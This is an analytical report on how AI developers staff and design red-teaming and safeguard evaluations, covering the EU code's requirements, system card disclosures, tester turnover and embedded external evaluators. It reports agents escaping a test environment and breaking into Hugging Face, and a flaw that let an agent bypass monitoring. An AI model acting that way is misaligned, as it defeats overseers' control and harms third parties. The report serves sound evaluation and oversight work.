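The most specific official standard is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

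The code expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. It lists three indications that someone has such expertise:

- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

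These standards apply to the teams responsible for evaluations. The code doesn't explicitly require every tester they hire to meet them, so a qualified team could apparently still use crowdworkers for some of the attacks. Three years in a relevant field also doesn't have to include any red teaming, so a biologist could qualify without ever having tried to jailbreak a model.

The code also says that teams need enough time, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this period covers designing, debugging, running and analyzing an evaluation, a team could spend 19 days on preparation and analysis and give each tester one day. The standard therefore protects evaluators from too short a schedule, but it doesn't guarantee that any tester attacks the model for long enough to learn how it responds.

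Another of the code's requirements is closer to the premise in the safety case. When companies test a model, they must at least match the ability of relevant misuse actors to draw out its capabilities. The more a company's decision about risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the code requires it to test that safeguard under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A company that relies heavily on a safeguard would find it hard to meet this standard with a few half-hour sessions.

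The code also normally requires companies to use independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents these clauses alongside the practices of eight AI companies. The code allows exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a company searches early but can't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

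In the code's quality standards, the European Commission lists large enough samples, control of confounding variables, and checks on agreement between human labelers among the ways to show that an evaluation is accurate. A company that compared two models using different testers, without accounting for the change, would fall short of the standard on confounding, although the code doesn't mention turnover.

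The UK's AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Clymer and colleagues say they drew many of their recommendations about testers' skills, incentives and access from these principles. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is instead a voluntary code on protecting AI systems from security threats, and the government wants it to become the basis of a global standard.

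### What system cards disclose about testers

Recent system cards often support the claim that a failure exists, and sometimes a comparison on fixed attacks. They disclose less of what readers need to calculate a success rate or judge a null result. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists 74 hours and 6,500 requests for Trajectory Labs, but not the number of people involved.

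The missing headcount makes a large difference. Under the generous assumptions that each of the 6,500 requests was a separate attack, that everyone contributed equally and that the within-person correlation was 0.2, the effective sample size would be about 25 with five people and about 240 with 50. But five people would have had nearly 15 hours each to learn how the model responds, compared with about an hour and a half each for 50.

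OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an AI attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps readers judge whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. For human testers, a developer could similarly report what share of the attacks came from people whose earlier work it had used for training.

Developers may record more than they publish. OpenAI says its account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers. Under the EU code, companies must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations on request, but the public versions can be summaries. A regulator may therefore be able to find out how many people tested a model and for how long, even if the public can't. Publishing the number of testers and the distribution of their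 hours would probably give attackers little help.

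## Which working arrangements would make the data more reliable?

The most useful change for comparing models would be to keep one old model unchanged and have every cohort of testers attack it. This wouldn't make testers more skilled or inventive, so a developer also needs other remedies. Most of the evidence for those remedies comes from crowdsourcing and software security.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main evidence | Main cost |
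|---|---|---|---|
| Retained panel with planned newcomers | Lost skill, repetitive attacks | Records of software bug hunters | Pay to keep people, recruitment each round |
| Overlapping cohorts and a reference model | A change of testers that looks like a change in the model | Statistical reasoning | Hours spent attacking an old model |
| Written handover | Newcomers relearning the same tricks | One expert's 10-minute jailbreak using a published weakness | Less variety, risk of leaks |
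| Longer windows | Tests that end before anyone can succeed | A few expert jailbreaks that took five to seven hours | Fewer testers |
| Paid training | Workers who don't know the policy or the method | Controlled experiments on other tasks | From 20 cents to about $120 per worker |
| Bounties | Too few kinds of attacker | Records of 35 software bounty programs | Prizes, uncertain hours |
| Published worker IDs, hours and experience | Readers who can't judge the statistics | Statistical reasoning | Some risk to privacy |

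### Records, training and handover

Publishing worker records lets readers calculate the effective number of attackers and check whether success depends on experience, though it doesn't improve the attacks or labels themselves. Each attack would need a random worker ID, a time stamp and the worker's hours on the project so far. Each worker's ID should stay the same from round to round, or a retained panel will look like a series of new ones.

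Workers should report their earlier experience themselves, because a vendor's records don't include work for other vendors. The developer could publish this information in broad bands, such as under 10 hours or over 100, since an exact career history could identify someone in a team of five specialists.

Training labelers with worked examples is cheap enough to make sense even for a single session. Individual feedback from experts costs far more, so a developer might keep it for people who are likely to return.

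Handover notes could save newcomers hours of searching, but may also make everyone try the same things. In the Korean study, most of the strategies participants used were on the card they had received. The developer could have newcomers start without notes and give the notes to a random half of them midway through the session. The first part of the session would show what newcomers think of by themselves, and comparing the two groups in the second part would show whether the notes help.

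The notes should include attacks that the developer believes it has fixed. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. A manager had told one of them that engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. Avoiding known attacks may encourage new ideas, but it also means nobody checks that the fixes work.

### Longer windows and bounties

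More time per tester is worth paying for on topics where testers find no failures in short sessions. A developer could start with an hour per person on every topic, then give some testers 10 hours on the topics where no one found a failure. It should report the results of the two stages separately.

Bounties attract people a vendor might never recruit, but they are better for finding failures than for measuring how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the high end of the estimate for total hours was more than twice the low end, so any estimate of successes per hour would have been very uncertain.

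### One design for 600 hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 600 hours of work on each new model. It could keep 10 core testers from round to round and hire 60 newcomers each time. Both groups would attack the new model and the reference model.

| Work | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core testers attack the new model | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| Core testers attack the reference model | 10 | 2 | 20 |
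| Newcomers train | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Newcomers attack the new model | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Newcomers attack the reference model | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Labelers judge the results | varies | varies | 150 |

The core testers' 16 hours on the new model are more than twice the time experts have recently needed for biological and cyber misuse. At two minutes per label, the pace of the DICES raters, 150 hours would produce 4,500 labels. If newcomers make five attacks an hour, they would make 1,200 attacks, and labeling each one three times would use 3,600 labels. The remaining 900 could cover the core testers' attacks and a set of old outputs that every cohort of labelers judges again.

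The developer should assign harmful requests at random, vary which model people attack first, and avoid telling them which is which. The design would then allow several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps measure |
|---|---|
| The same testers on the new model and the reference model | How much harder the new model is to attack |
| This round's newcomers and the last round's, on the reference model | Whether recruitment brought in stronger or weaker testers |
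| Core testers and newcomers on the new model | The combined advantage of experience and selection |
| Core testers on the reference model in successive rounds | Practice, including familiarity with that model |
| Successive cohorts of labelers on the same old outputs | Changes in what labelers count as harmful |

For example, suppose newcomers succeed in 12% of attacks on the new model in the first round and 8% in the second, when a newer model has replaced it. The newer model looks safer. But suppose the first group also succeeded in 20% of attacks on the reference model, and the second group in only 14%. The odds of success on each new model, relative to the reference model, are:

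first round: (0.12 ÷ 0.88) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.55

second round: (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 0.53

The ratios are almost the same, so most of the apparent improvement came from weaker testers. This assumes that a weaker group's odds of success fall by the same proportion on both models.

The corrected comparison is not very precise. Even if all attacks were independent, the 95% interval would run from 43% lower odds on the newer model to 67% higher. Dividing newcomers' time equally between the two models would narrow the interval only slightly and leave less time to search the new model for failures. A developer with this budget could detect a large improvement but not a modest one.

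The reference model can also become easier to attack without changing, because people publish jailbreaks for it. Newcomers who had read about these jailbreaks would break the reference model more often, which would make the new model look safer by comparison than it is. The developer could introduce another reference model every few rounds and use both for one round, so that earlier and later results can be compared.

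Keeping the core together would take some effort. If its members left at the same rate as workers in the psychology laboratories' pools, two or three of the 10 would be gone after three months. The developer could replace them with newcomers who did well, as long as it expects that some did well by luck.

### Embedded evaluators in 2026

In the fall of 2026, two AI developers began giving outside evaluators longer engagements and much deeper access than contract testers usually have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні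 співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, but can't veto METR's reports.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of these stays are fairly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027.

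Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who criticized the assessors' narrow scopes and lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the program falls short of the chief executive's promise of employee-level access.

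Such access was useful even for a short period in two earlier pilots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in which changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around the monitoring. METR said some of the flaws would have been very hard to notice without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

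The other pilot was an investigation at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site but needed six. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, partly because evaluators can run out of time and partly because the systems they study keep changing.

Contract testers who see only a finished model would miss many of these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development.

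But a few embedded evaluators can't replace a large group of testers for estimating how often attacks succeed. With a within-person correlation of 0.2, six people provide an effective sample size of at most 30, however many attacks they make. Even if every attack failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be about 10%. Six specialists also can't supply the range of languages, jobs and experiences of discrimination that a larger group could.

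Outside evaluators could check the developer's use of contract testers. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluation transcripts can show that a developer relied on weak attacks. An evaluator with access to those transcripts and the vendor's records could also report how many people took part and how long they worked, even if the developer doesn't publish the records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

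### The case against long tenure

Evaluators who stay longer may become too close to the company they are testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or become friendly with its staff. Rotating evaluators reduces this risk, but each replacement has to learn the developer's systems. Colleagues who don't work on site could also review the findings.

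Funding can threaten evaluators' independence, however long they stay in the job. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and equipment.

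Short engagements don't prevent pressure on testers. One tester at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the defenders should win. Another outsourced tester's team found a way to pause the sensors behind an AI weather system, and managers ordered them to stop the attacks. Contractors who need another project may find such pressure harder to resist than permanent staff do.

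Familiarity with a model's training can also narrow a tester's ideas. One interviewee, a university researcher, said that red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws suggested by that training and become less creative. This is one person's opinion, and Ren and colleagues didn't compare the attacks of new and long-serving testers, but it gives a developer a reason to keep some new testers away from its engineers.

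The most serious objection is harm to the testers. Ren and colleagues report that most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and that testers relied on one another or coped alone. One woman said reviewing AI-generated pornography had gradually become women's work at her company. Uncomfortable men moved to other tasks or left, she said, while managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit. A vendor trying to reduce turnover could repeat this pattern by giving the worst material to whoever seems least able to leave.

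In the Korean study, Kim and colleagues found that even one session can be distressing, although they had already excluded seven applicants who showed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress. A commercial project without such screening might hire more vulnerable people. But the participants also reported a greater sense of agency and empowerment from protecting others. The researchers measured people just before and after the activity, so their results can't show what months of this work would do.

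Replacing testers spreads the exposure over more people, but may not reduce the total harm. If harm is proportional to time, 10 people who each spend 20 hours on disturbing material suffer as much in total as 100 people who each spend two. Replacing testers reduces the total if later hours do more damage than early ones, but could increase it if people become hardened. Neither study followed testers for long enough to tell which happens.

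Labelers who become desensitized to disturbing material could also start marking harmful outputs as safe. The old outputs in the 600-hour design would help reveal this, because a labeler should not rate the same material as less and less harmful over time. A developer could limit weekly hours on disturbing topics and let core testers switch topics without losing pay.

Keeping evaluators is expensive too. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Few developers could afford that, though a small retained panel would cost far less.

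### Can AI replace contract testers?

Automation already removes part of the turnover problem, because a developer can save an AI attacker and an AI judge and test every new model with the same versions.

People's advantage over automated attackers may have shrunk or disappeared since it was measured. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, people succeeded in over 70% of attempts against defenses that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. But the people could hold a conversation, while each automated attack was a single message. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that AI attackers can now adapt over many messages too.

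Kim and colleagues cite other research in which human red teams were better at finding stereotypes that depend on context or culture. People may keep that advantage longer, since an AI attacker can't easily look for insults that neither it nor its developer would recognize.

Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but avoided the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The study appeared in November 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so these complaints may no longer apply.

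One interviewee had trouble finding enough convincing misinformation to test a model, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each example in many ways. His whole team adopted the method. Automating the rewrites gave a small team far more attacks, but all the versions of a false story still relied on the same idea.

People also have to check the AI's work. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Better agents would need less checking, but a developer would still have to show that they were reliable enough to support its claim.

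Someone also has to decide what counts as harm and label the examples that show whether an AI judge applies that standard. As automation spreads, fewer people may do this work, and each mistake will affect more data. One careless labeler among 300 might spoil a few hundred labels, but on a team of six whose examples determine which AI judge to use, the same person could affect every label in the dataset. A developer that replaces most of its contract testers with AI therefore has more reason to train the remaining ones well, keep some of them from one model to the next, and record who they are.
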